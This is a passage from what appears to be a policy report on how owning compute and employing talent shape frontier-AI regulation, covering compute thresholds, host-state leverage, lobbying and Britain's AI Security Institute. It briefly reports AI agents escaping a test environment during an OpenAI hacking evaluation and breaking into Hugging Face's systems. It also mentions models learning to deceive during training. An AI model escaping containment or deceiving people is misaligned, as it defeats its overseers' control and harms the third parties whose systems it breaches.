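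Compute can be measured, so lawmakers can write rules with numerical thresholds that inspectors can check. Officials can count chips, and each type of chip has a known speed and memory. A regulator can use a data centre's capacity to estimate how large a model it could train, then compare that estimate with a developer's account of a training run.

The last property is concentrated supply. New suppliers take years to enter, so a buyer refused by the existing ones has almost no alternative. The power to cut off a buyer belongs to whoever governs the suppliers, and a state does not gain it by hosting data centres. Malaysia can inspect or close the sites in Johor, but Washington's November 2026 rule on rented chips restricts who may use them, and it does not require Malaysia's consent.

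Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties. They rate talent low on quantifiability and medium on the rest, because skill has no common unit and civil liberties limit how far a state may track or direct people. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements. Sastry and colleagues also rate a finished model low on detectability and only medium on excludability, which suggests that a host's control is greatest before training ends.

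### Weaponized interdependence

Political scientists have studied this kind of power in banking and on the internet. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that newcomers to a network tend to join where many others already are, so a few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic. SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks, served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Its founders wanted something faster and safer than telex and did not intend it as a tool for governments.

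A state with physical or legal jurisdiction over a network hub can gather information from what passes through it or shut others out of it. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon and chokepoint effects. To use either, the state also needs suitable laws and agencies at home. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies had these and could both watch and exclude, so long as they agreed. On the internet, Washington could oblige the big American companies to hand over information, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that another country be excluded. The United States was central to both networks, so its position alone cannot explain the difference.

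Such institutions come out of domestic political fights and are slow to change, partly because people fear that their own government will turn new powers on them. The theory therefore relies less on resources to explain power than it first appears to. A state's position in the network and its institutions each make the other more useful, and a state that lacks one entirely gets nothing from the other. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor *can* exploit its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage, which leaves open whether it will.

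The United States had an export-licensing agency long before it had frontier models, so it could restrict chips in 2022 and a model in June 2026 without passing a new statute. The EU has legal powers but may lack the staff to use them. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand evaluations of models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of global revenue, even if the provider is based outside the EU, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a finding by the group Pour Demain that the AI Office's projected staff and budget look inadequate. The group recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

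The analogy with banking is limited because a bank cut off from SWIFT loses the service at once, whereas chips already delivered and models already copied keep working. Control over chip supply therefore mostly affects how fast a rival's compute grows, and has much less effect on what the rival already has.

### Compute thresholds in law

A compute threshold is a legal trigger that applies duties to models trained with more than a stated number of operations. Engineers estimate that number with a rule of thumb:

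C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text it is trained on. The factor is 6 because each parameter requires about two operations to process a token and about four more to calculate how to adjust that parameter.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

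This is above a threshold of 10²⁵ and below one of 10²⁶. Trained on the same text, the model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach the higher threshold. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's peak, the 20,000-chip cluster described earlier would finish the original run in about 52 days. The host state would find it hard to miss a site drawing 25 megawatts for more than seven weeks.

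| Law | Threshold | Further conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Developers may rebut the presumption of systemic risk; the Commission may add models below the line | Enforceable against model providers since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Same revenue test | In force from January 2027 |
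| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Same revenue test; yearly independent audits | Signed July 2026 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ | Model must also be state of the art and able to affect life, safety or basic rights widely | In force since January 2026, with at least a year's grace before fines |

Neither number marks a known point at which models become dangerous. In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado traces 10²⁶ to the Biden administration's 2023 executive order, issued when no model on the market had crossed that threshold. Korean officials based their figure partly on the American one.

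South Korea's further conditions matter a great deal. Maldonado writes that Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10²⁶ in February 2025, but *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that eleven months later the Korean government believed no model anywhere met its criteria. It is also unclear how binding the Korean threshold is. Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* treats it as part of the law, along with a duty to report safety incidents within 24 hours, but Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* says the final decree left out the draft's safety provisions.

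These laws can apply to a model wherever it is trained. The American state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The Korean law covers foreign firms whose systems may affect Korean users. The amount of compute determines which developers have duties, but wanting to sell in these markets gives them a reason to comply.

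Hosting a training cluster gives a state a way to check what AI developers report. Under the EU's AI Act, providers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the Commission depends heavily on what they tell it. A state that hosts the training cluster could compare that notice with the data centre's records.

Governments also differ over who may change the threshold. The AI Act gives the Commission the task of amending it as technology evolves (European Commission, *Article 51*). In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Early drafts of California's law would have let the attorney general rewrite the definitions. In the final version, a state department recommends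 changes, but only the Legislature can adopt them (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). Politics can therefore keep a threshold out of date, even if updating it looks like a technical matter.

### Where the lever weakens

Four developments reduce what a government can do through compute, though they do not all weaken hosts and thresholds equally.

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given capability. If they cut it to a third each year, the model in the example would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 4 × 10²⁴ after two, below even the European line. A smaller cluster could then train it, so the host would also find the training harder to spot. Running models is getting cheaper as well. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of running a model to reach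 a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In one especially steep case, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. Training costs need not fall as fast.

Developers also use more compute when running models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the example of OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that performs better on many tasks when it has longer to work on them. Its small version, o1-mini, almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ operations in training but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 8 × 10¹¹ for the 400-billion-parameter model. After 45 trillion tokens, running that model would have used as much compute as training it, and the compute used to run it doesn't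 count towards the usual threshold.

This trend does less harm to hosts. Sastry and colleagues note that a model in high demand needs thousands of chips in specialised data centres. A state with those centres can see and interrupt large-scale use even if the training happened elsewhere. Countries in the Compute South, which have only older chips, might even gain some leverage.

Distillation is a more serious problem for both. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates 2 trillion tokens of text and a model a tenth of its size is trained on them. Generating the text takes about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations and training the smaller model takes 4.8 × 10²³, which together come to about a fifth of the European threshold. Including the larger model's training brings the total to nearly four times the threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticises an industry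 body's counting method for leaving the larger model out. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but the amendments of March 2026 removed them.

Finally, anyone can download an open-weight model and run it, and the state that hosted its training cannot recall the copies. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best of them in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The lag is at least roughly six and a half months, which is the gap between the best American and Chinese models of any kind. If dangerous abilities spread at the same pace as general ones, a government that stops a model at home may gain little more than half a year before people elsewhere can run something similar. That may be long enough to repair vulnerable software, but it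 does not give the government lasting control.

### Regulating uses or companies instead

Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, think regulators are wrong to focus on compute. In their analogy, small Fiats driven at 90 miles an hour by inexperienced teenagers are more dangerous than a more powerful pickup truck driven slowly by careful adults. Similarly, a small model in a sensitive setting may do more harm than a large one in a laboratory.

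They want regulators to look at what a model is for and whether its training data suits that purpose. A model trained mainly on English-language medical literature from North American hospitals may fail on records from rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa, and later adjustment cannot fully correct the mismatch. Regulators would not detect this problem with a compute threshold. They accept that heavy compute use may still justify a closer look.

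Ball and Ramakrishnan had answered much of this a month earlier. A model that learns to deceive people probably does so in training, and the hospital or bank that later uses it has little chance of noticing. Lawmakers also cannot list all the uses of a general-purpose system in advance. HB 1709, a Texas bill that tried to regulate AI by use, might have required a business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media. Sastry and colleagues add that regulators cannot reliably find every copy of a model in use, especially if someone has stolen it.

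These replies are strong for the most extreme dangers but weak for Frazier and Reddie's clinic, where the harm does depend on the setting. Maldonado's answer is to use frontier statutes for mass casualties and similar catastrophes, and other laws for discrimination and misuse of data.

But Ball and Ramakrishnan do not favour compute thresholds either. They ask whether a threshold should count failed training runs, the compute used to make artificial training data, or a model's learning after release. States could answer differently, and developers could arrange their work to stay just below the line. They would apply the rules to companies instead, as financial regulators do with banks. For example, the rules could cover companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. Companies at the frontier change more slowly than models, and some dangers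 are not properties of a model, such as the risk that a company fails to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies.

One reply is that applying a threshold to each model keeps the rules narrow. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) defends thresholds for this reason, but warns that compute thresholds are particularly likely to go out of date. Maldonado cites a projection that about 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which would make that threshold a poor guide to who is at the frontier.

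A spending test can also miss developers, since a company that distils someone else's model may never spend $1 billion. Accountants can also dispute what counts as AI research, just as engineers can dispute what counts as training. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, combines the two tests. It would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. This spares small firms but misses more developers, because falling short on either test is enough to be exempt.

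ARI and Maldonado would both eventually define frontier models by what they can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding any would subject developers to the law. The objection is much weaker if a government can test the models itself, which takes talent more than compute.

### Does hosting supply a motive?

A state that hosts compute can inspect it, count it and interrupt its use. If hosting compute also gave states a reason to use these powers, the places with the most compute should tend to regulate first or most strictly.

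Rules for frontier AI have not closely followed where the compute is. The EU, where American companies run most of the AI data centres, set a training-compute threshold ten times lower than the American states did. The United States hosted most of the world's AI compute throughout 2023 to 2025, but its federal policy changed with the administration. Biden's set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a 2023 executive order, which Trump's revoked in January 2025. By August 2026 California, New York and Illinois were the only American states with frontier laws. Virginia and Texas had none, although Northern Virginia has the largest concentration of data centres in the world and Texas is the site of several of the biggest AI projects. These are only a few cases, and Illinois has many data centres too, so they cannot rule out that hosting compute has a modest effect.

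The effect may be weak, for two reasons. A cyberattack that uses a frontier model can reach any country, even one with no AI chips, so hosting compute barely changes a state's exposure to the worst dangers. And the problems that data centres cause locally give residents a motive to regulate the buildings rather than the models.

Hosting can even give a state a reason to regulate leniently. Frazier and Reddie warn that compute thresholds may push developers to move their training to places with looser rules. A finished data centre cannot move, which strengthens the host's position. But chips go out of date within a few years, so a government that wants the next investment has to consider how it treats the current one. California seems to be an exception, since it regulated early despite having a great deal to lose, but its companies and engineers set it apart more than its compute does.

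## What power owning compute and employing talent gives companies

A government that regulates frontier AI companies usually needs something from them. It may want their investment, use their models in its armed forces, or rely on them to learn what the models can do. Structural power is the influence a company has because of this dependence, even if it does not lobby. Instrumental power is the influence it gains through deliberate acts such as lobbying, donating and hiring former officials. The resource explanation relies mainly on structural power, because it has to account for how compute and talent could affect the rules regardless of who is in office.

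### Lindblom's argument and a test of it

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic account of this power in his 1977 book *Politics and Markets*. In a market economy, companies decide where capital goes, and governments need that capital for growth. A rule that hurts profits also reduces investment, an effect Lindblom called an "automatic punishing recoil". Officials who foresee the loss of investment drop the rule, so companies don't have to make threats.

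Critics replied that business often loses political fights. Culpepper, in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, accepts that the older theory struggled to explain this. The political scientists Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson gave fear of disinvestment a smaller role. They thought it could rule out some options but could not determine which of the remaining ones a government would choose.

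Culpepper and Reinke, in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts*, made the idea easier to test by asking what a company would have left if it refused a government's offer, which they call its outside option. A bank's outside option depends on how much of its future income the government can affect. In the 2008 financial crisis, the US government made all the major banks take public capital, including healthy ones that did not want the state as a shareholder. These banks made their money in the United States and had too much to lose by defying its regulators. In Britain, one large bank with most of its revenue abroad refused, and the government's plan to recapitalise the whole industry collapsed. The healthy British banks raised money privately, which left taxpayers with shares in the weakest ones. Instrumental power predicts instead that the American banks would get the better deal, because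 they had far more lobbying power than the British ones.

Culpepper (2016), in *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*, concludes that companies and states depend on each other, and that the outcome of that dependence is neither automatic nor fixed in advance. For frontier AI, this implies that the same American company, with the same chips and engineers, should be weak against Washington and strong against London. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American and have most of their compute in the United States, so Washington can reach nearly everything they own. Britain can reach very little apart from Google DeepMind's laboratories in London.

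### Fear of losing investment

Companies and their trade groups often warn that strict rules will drive business away. ACT's *Antitrust at a Crossroads* predicts that "capital and talent will migrate" if the United States copies European rules. Such warnings are weak evidence of structural power, because a trade group would make them whether or not its members planned to move. Stronger evidence would be records showing that officials softened a rule because they expected investment to leave, or a pattern of weaker rules in places that companies can easily leave. *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy* describes how a threat can become credible once companies have withheld investment and won concessions for bringing it back. After that, the threat alone may be enough to win further concessions.

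Hacker and Pierson argued that federal systems strengthen business because companies can move between states without leaving the country. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill on AI safety after technology companies invoked the international race to innovate. But the state enacted SB 53 a year later, though it depended on those companies no less. SB 53 applies wherever a developer is based, so a company that moved its engineers to Texas would still have to comply unless it gave up its Californian customers.

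How easily a company can leave a country also depends on earlier political decisions, an argument Farrell and Newman make about global business in general in *Structuring Power*. For example, if a company threatened to build its next cluster abroad, the US government could deny it the exception for American-owned buyers in the November 2026 chip rule.

### A game between governments and companies

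*AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold 2025) models the choices governments and companies make about regulation as a game. The simple version has one government, the companies it wants to regulate, and a foreign country with looser rules. The government first decides whether to regulate conduct on its own territory. The companies then comply, withdraw from the market, or evade the rule by moving the regulated activity abroad while still selling to customers at home. If they evade it, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad.

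The article has no equations, but the companies' choice is easy to write down. Let π be a company's profit from the market before any costs of regulation, c the cost of complying and e the cost of evading. The company

- complies if c ≤ e and c ≤ π
- evades if e < c and e ≤ π
- withdraws if c and e are both greater than π.

Suppose a country's market is worth 100 to a company, complying with the country's law costs 30 and evading it costs 10. The company will evade. If the government extends its law abroad and raises the cost of evasion to 50, the company will comply. If the market were worth only 20, the same change would make the company leave. The government of a large market can therefore demand more of companies than the government of a small one, whichever country owns the chips.

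Google Books has been cited as an example of evasion. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on fair use, and then showed extracts to Europeans. AI developers may be able to do something similar. The AI Act requires them to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether that law covers training outside the EU.

The full version adds rivalry between governments. A company can share its gains with a country that offers looser rules, as technology companies did when they brought well-paid jobs to Ireland. Lancieri and his co-authors treat this as regulatory capture, which means steering regulation towards the industry's interests and away from the public's. A summary of the article by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold gives the Irish privacy regulator as an example of successful capture. Governments can respond by extending their laws abroad,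 agreeing on common rules or closing their markets. The result depends on how much governments' preferences differ and how much companies gain from selling one product everywhere.

| Outcome | When it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Many local regimes | Adapting the product is cheap and governments tolerate some evasion | Consumer protection |
| Harmonisation | Separate rules are costly and governments can bridge their differences | Merger review |
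| One country's rules spread (the "Brussels effect") | Companies prefer one product and other governments don't object | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers |
| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Google and Meta leaving China |

Lancieri and colleagues predict fragmentation in AI with occasional bursts of cooperation, perhaps within blocs of friendly countries. Their forecast depends on the assumption that governments see AI leadership as a matter of national security and will accept worse models to keep control. The need for scale works against fragmentation. They also expected data to replace chips as the main bottleneck, but the US government was still tightening its chip controls in November 2026.

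There are small signs of a Brussels effect. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) mentions that Anthropic adopted the EU's watermarking standard for all its users. The model's larger limitation is that it takes each government's preferences as given, so it can show whether a rule will survive once companies respond, but not why one government wanted it and another did not.

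### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how bargaining power can pass from a company to the government of the country it invests in. A mining company can demand generous terms before it invests, because it can choose between countries. Once it has dug the mine, it cannot move it, so the government can raise taxes or tighten rules. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. Lancieri and colleagues similarly expect companies with large, indivisible assets in a country to find it hardest to evade its rules, because the state can seize those assets.

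A data centre fits this theory only in part, because its chips lose their value quickly. Suppose that chips account for 60 percent of the cost of a site and lose their value evenly over five years, while the building and power connection account for 40 percent and last 20 years. After three years, 58 percent of the original investment is still exposed to the host's decisions. After five years, only 30 percent is, and the company must decide whether to spend another 60 percent of the original cost on new chips. It can therefore bargain with its host again before buying each generation of chips, whereas a mining company has already spent most of its money.

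The company that has sunk its capital in a site may also not be the one the host country wants to govern. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so a host that threatens a site has more hold over Oracle or Amazon than over the developer. The developer can copy a trained model to another country, and its engineers can move too if they can get visas. Most hosts therefore gain bargaining power over the site's owner for a few years, but hardly any over the developer. The United States is the exception, since it has the chips, the staff and the head offices, and can restrict what leaves the country.

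### Reliance on companies for defence

A government that uses a company's models for defence or public services has a reason to treat that company gently. The best evidence of whether it does comes from cases where the company refuses a government request. If the government cannot replace the company, it will probably give way or at least avoid a fight.

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. It argued that the technology was too unreliable for the battlefield without strict safeguards. The department cancelled a $200 million deal, designated the company a "supply chain risk" and signed an agreement with OpenAI for similar classified work, according to the newspaper Mint. Officials normally use this designation for suppliers that might expose military systems to sabotage. Segal's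 *The AI Balance of Power* describes its use here as an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other American technology companies.

The government depended on Anthropic to some extent. Segal points out that the company's model Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran even as the Pentagon made the designation. Anthropic also had an outside option, because it could afford to lose the contract. But its refusal did not give it control over policy, because the Pentagon had another supplier.

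A single frontier company therefore has less power over the government than the whole industry would have if it acted together. If every frontier company had refused the same uses, the Pentagon would have had to accept the limits, force a company to cooperate or build its own models. Building them would have been hard. Segal reports that Washington spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times as much. The government did not need to build its own models because several capable companies were competing for its contracts.

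This case fits the prediction that American companies are weak against Washington, as does the export-control order that followed in June. To get that order lifted, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on future releases and to report malicious activity. But OpenAI was just as exposed to American law and got a contract. The outcomes differed because of Anthropic's refusal and how the administration chose to respond, neither of which could be predicted from the distribution of compute.

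### What regulators cannot check

Regulators also depend on companies for knowledge. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* argues that lawmakers without expertise turn to the companies they mean to regulate, so incumbents end up writing the rules. To show this, a researcher would need to find rules that followed a company's account when officials could not check it, and rules that changed once officials could.

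In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a closed test environment during one of OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research wrote a 91-page report on the incident. According to the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, as reported by Broadband Breakfast, they worked unpaid, without all the relevant files, and with $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. Frazier fears a "tokenocracy", in which only those who can afford to run the models can hold their makers to account. The incident is good evidence that outside investigators depend on the company they are investigating, though it does not show that any rule became weaker as a result.

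Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislatures cannot gather the information they need about a fast-moving technology, and that large companies will capture whatever agency they set up. Dickinson would therefore leave most problems to general law on negligence, fraud and contracts. But courts need information too, and someone suing over the Hugging Face break-in would need the same files that the evaluators lacked, and would get them only after the damage. Governments could also try to improve their own knowledge by hiring people who understand the technology.

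### Britain has the experts but not the law

Britain has built expertise in government through its AI Security Institute (AISI), which was founded in 2023 and has an international reputation for testing frontier models well. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of its American counterpart at about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's. Yet Britain was not among the first to adopt binding rules, which suggests that lack of expertise is not what prevents them.

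The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised legislation for developers of the most powerful models. According to *The upcoming King's Speech*, a March 2026 opinion piece in Computer Weekly, there had been talk of a draft bill by the end of 2024 and a consultation in late 2025, but neither had appeared. Andy Burnham, also of Labour, became prime minister in July 2026. As of December 1, his government had still not committed to new laws, according to *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026).

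AISI therefore inspects models only because companies let it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release or disclosure of incidents. Voluntary cooperation also doesn't settle what happens when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee wants a separate regulator whose powers would include pausing risky training and blocking releases.

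Several things may have stopped the promised bill, and the evidence for them differs in quality.

- *Economic growth.* Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, describe a government that wants both growth from AI and protection against its risks. Its action plan of January 2025 contained 50 recommendations, but stronger AI legislation was not among them. This is direct evidence of the government's priorities, though not of any threat by a company.
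- *American pressure.* Davé (2026), in *AI Report Card Update!*, suspects a "Washington effect", in which American caution about regulation made other governments hold back. The timing fits, since the bill stalled around the start of Trump's second term. But this is a law firm's opinion, and the action plan dates from the same month. South Korea also brought its AI law into force in January 2026, so American caution does not stop every ally.
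- *Fear of losing access.* Companies might cooperate less with AISI if a law made them its adversaries. However, holding back did not protect that access. The Trump administration blocked testers outside the United States from seeing frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. AISI had resumed testing by October 2026.
- *Disagreement and low priority.* Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that AI seemed "largely peripheral" for Burnham when he took office.

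The best-supported explanation for the delay is that ministers put growth first and never settled what the law should do. Britain's dependence on foreign companies probably made delay more attractive. Ritchie and colleagues judge that Britain lacks America's direct influence over the industry and the EU's market power, so companies facing strict rules would have less to lose by leaving Britain than by leaving a larger market. Without cabinet papers or a minister's account, nobody can say how much the fear of companies leaving influenced ministers. Party allegiance alone explains little, because seven of the eleven MPs on the committee that called for a law belong to Labour.

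Since the summer, the danger from AI has changed the debate more than anything else. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that, after the break-ins by AI agents, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised in October to legislate "wherever necessary", but the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found no new power, timetable or duty on developers in his speech. In late November, a cyberattack that used AI tools hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and AISI warned Burnham in a letter about the course of AI development. The prime minister then took personal charge of the issue. Employing talent gave the state real influence, since AISI's experts helped put the danger on the agenda, but they could not make the government pass a law.

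### Employees as actors

Companies have less control over their engineers than over the chips they own, because engineers may quit, refuse a task or speak in public. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They may have appealed to a government instead of their own managers because a company that slows down alone could lose ground to its rivals.

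Several company leaders also called for slower development that September. The employees may have influenced them, but both groups had just seen AI agents break out of test environments, so the order of events is weak evidence of that influence. Stronger evidence would be a company that resisted a demand from outsiders but changed its policy when staff threatened to leave over the same issue.

When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within days. The employees had leverage because so many of them signed, Microsoft was ready to hire them all, and OpenAI was worth little without them. But they used it to restore a chief executive, and many had a financial stake in the company's success. For those employees, demanding slower development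 on principle would mean acting against their financial interest.

Employees have less leverage over governments, but politicians listen to them. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote on social media that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10 percent. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that such warnings, together with the summer's incidents, drew British lawmakers' attention. Labour MP Darren Jones wrote to the prime minister that governments must step in whether or not the warnings were genuine.

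Employees can put themselves at risk by speaking out. Former employees told the Commons committee that contractual restrictions and financial disincentives discourage staff from raising concerns, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee wants stronger protection for whistleblowers. Foreign engineers in the United States face a further risk, since losing a job can mean losing a visa. Companies can also replace one engineer who resigns much more easily than a whole team.

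Staff have leverage because few other people can do their work. The automated development that the letter's signatories want to pace would weaken that leverage, because a company whose models did most of its research would need fewer people who could object. Whoever owned the compute would then hold more of the power that now comes from talent.

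## Company lobbying and election spending

Compute and talent could also affect oversight through lobbying and election spending, the main forms of instrumental power, because frontier AI makes its owners rich and they can spend some of the money on politics. For this to happen, the spending has to change what governments do and the spenders have to want the same thing, but in the 2026 American elections they had opposing goals.

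### Theories of capture and pressure

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek out regulation and that it mostly benefits them. An industry can supply the votes and money politicians need, and in return it gets favours such as protection from new competitors. A licensing rule, for example, may cost would-be rivals much more than it costs established firms. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues note that most people who write about regulatory capture in AI have Stigler's version in mind. For a divided AI industry, his theory predicts that the largest developers will ask for strict rules, that smaller firms and their investors will resist, and that politicians will side with whoever offers them more.

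Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often defeat large ones. A law affects everyone in a group whether or not they campaigned over it, so each member is tempted to let others pay. Suppose a rule would cost five equal firms $1 billion in total, and a $50 million campaign would stop it. Each firm stands to lose $200 million, so any one would gain by paying for the whole campaign. If 100 million citizens shared the same loss equally, each would lose $10 and have little reason to organise. Olson also expected the members with the most at stake to pay most of the cost.

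On this reasoning, both sides of a divided AI industry can organise, because each needs only a handful of donors. The public may also gain a rich ally if one side happens to share its goals. Olson's theory does not predict which side wins.

Gary Becker took up that question in 1983, in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*. In his model a group's success depends on how much pressure it applies relative to its opponents, so the efforts of the two sides partly cancel out. A standard formula for contests, simpler than Becker's own, gives the chance that the side wanting strict rules wins as

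p = x / (x + y)

where x is its spending and y is its opponents'. If both double their spending, p stays the same. Becker added that wasteful policies are harder to sustain, because a rule that costs the losers far more than it brings the winners gives the losers more reason to fight. His theory predicts that a divided industry will spend a lot and that neither side will get all it wants.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would also face pressure from teachers, doctors, banks, lawyers and media companies, whose work AI threatens. It adds that in recent decades technology firms have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors, which counts against Stigler's version.

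### Two studies of influence on American policy

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and grantmakers. Most interviewees were in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Wei and colleagues use the term "capture" only when industry influence leads to a policy that harms the public, so lobbying alone does not qualify.

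Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy had been captured by then, though many were worried about how much influence the industry had. The majority feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all, rather than the excessive rules that Stigler's theory leads one to expect. They mentioned these channels of influence most often:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
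| Direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing the information officials receive | 9 |
| Officials' deference to high-status people in the industry | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These numbers reflect what experts noticed, which may differ from what worked. The interviewer showed the experts a list of channels before asking which mattered, and Wei and colleagues found some of them through personal contacts. The experts also proposed 14 goals for AI regulation, so they could easily have disagreed about whether a given law was against the public interest. Campaign donations are not among the six channels, but the first big AI election fund did not appear until a year and a half later.

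*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examines news coverage of large international AI events. It identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. Because the study relies on news stories, it is better evidence of what companies try than of whether they succeed.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested one channel more directly. American agencies usually have to invite written comments before they make a rule, and companies could use this process to swamp officials with technical material that nobody else can match. The researchers gathered comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. After discarding short comments and mass mailings, they had 2,664, including 709 from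 businesses. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the model's accuracy against comments they had annotated by hand.

Businesses cited less than most other commenters. Comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which usually represent companies, cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses, so companies may leave the formal argument to their associations. Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work. Thirty-eight organisations of several kinds produced 55 percent of all self-citations.

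Tran and colleagues conclude that the comments give little support to the idea that companies capture regulators through this channel alone. However, the study does not measure whether officials acted on what they read. A company can describe an unpublished test of its own model without citing anything, and officials may take that more seriously than a heavily cited comment from a university. Companies can also use private meetings, congressional hearings and the press, where outsiders find it harder to compete. According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 percent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 percent of them.

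### What the companies want

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the most detailed proposal from a company leader. His proposed federal law would apply only to frontier companies and has five main elements, which Diario TI describes in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

- *Risk assessments.* Companies would assess a new frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as at release.
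- *Tests and audits.* Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- *Embedded evaluators.* Outside inspectors would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
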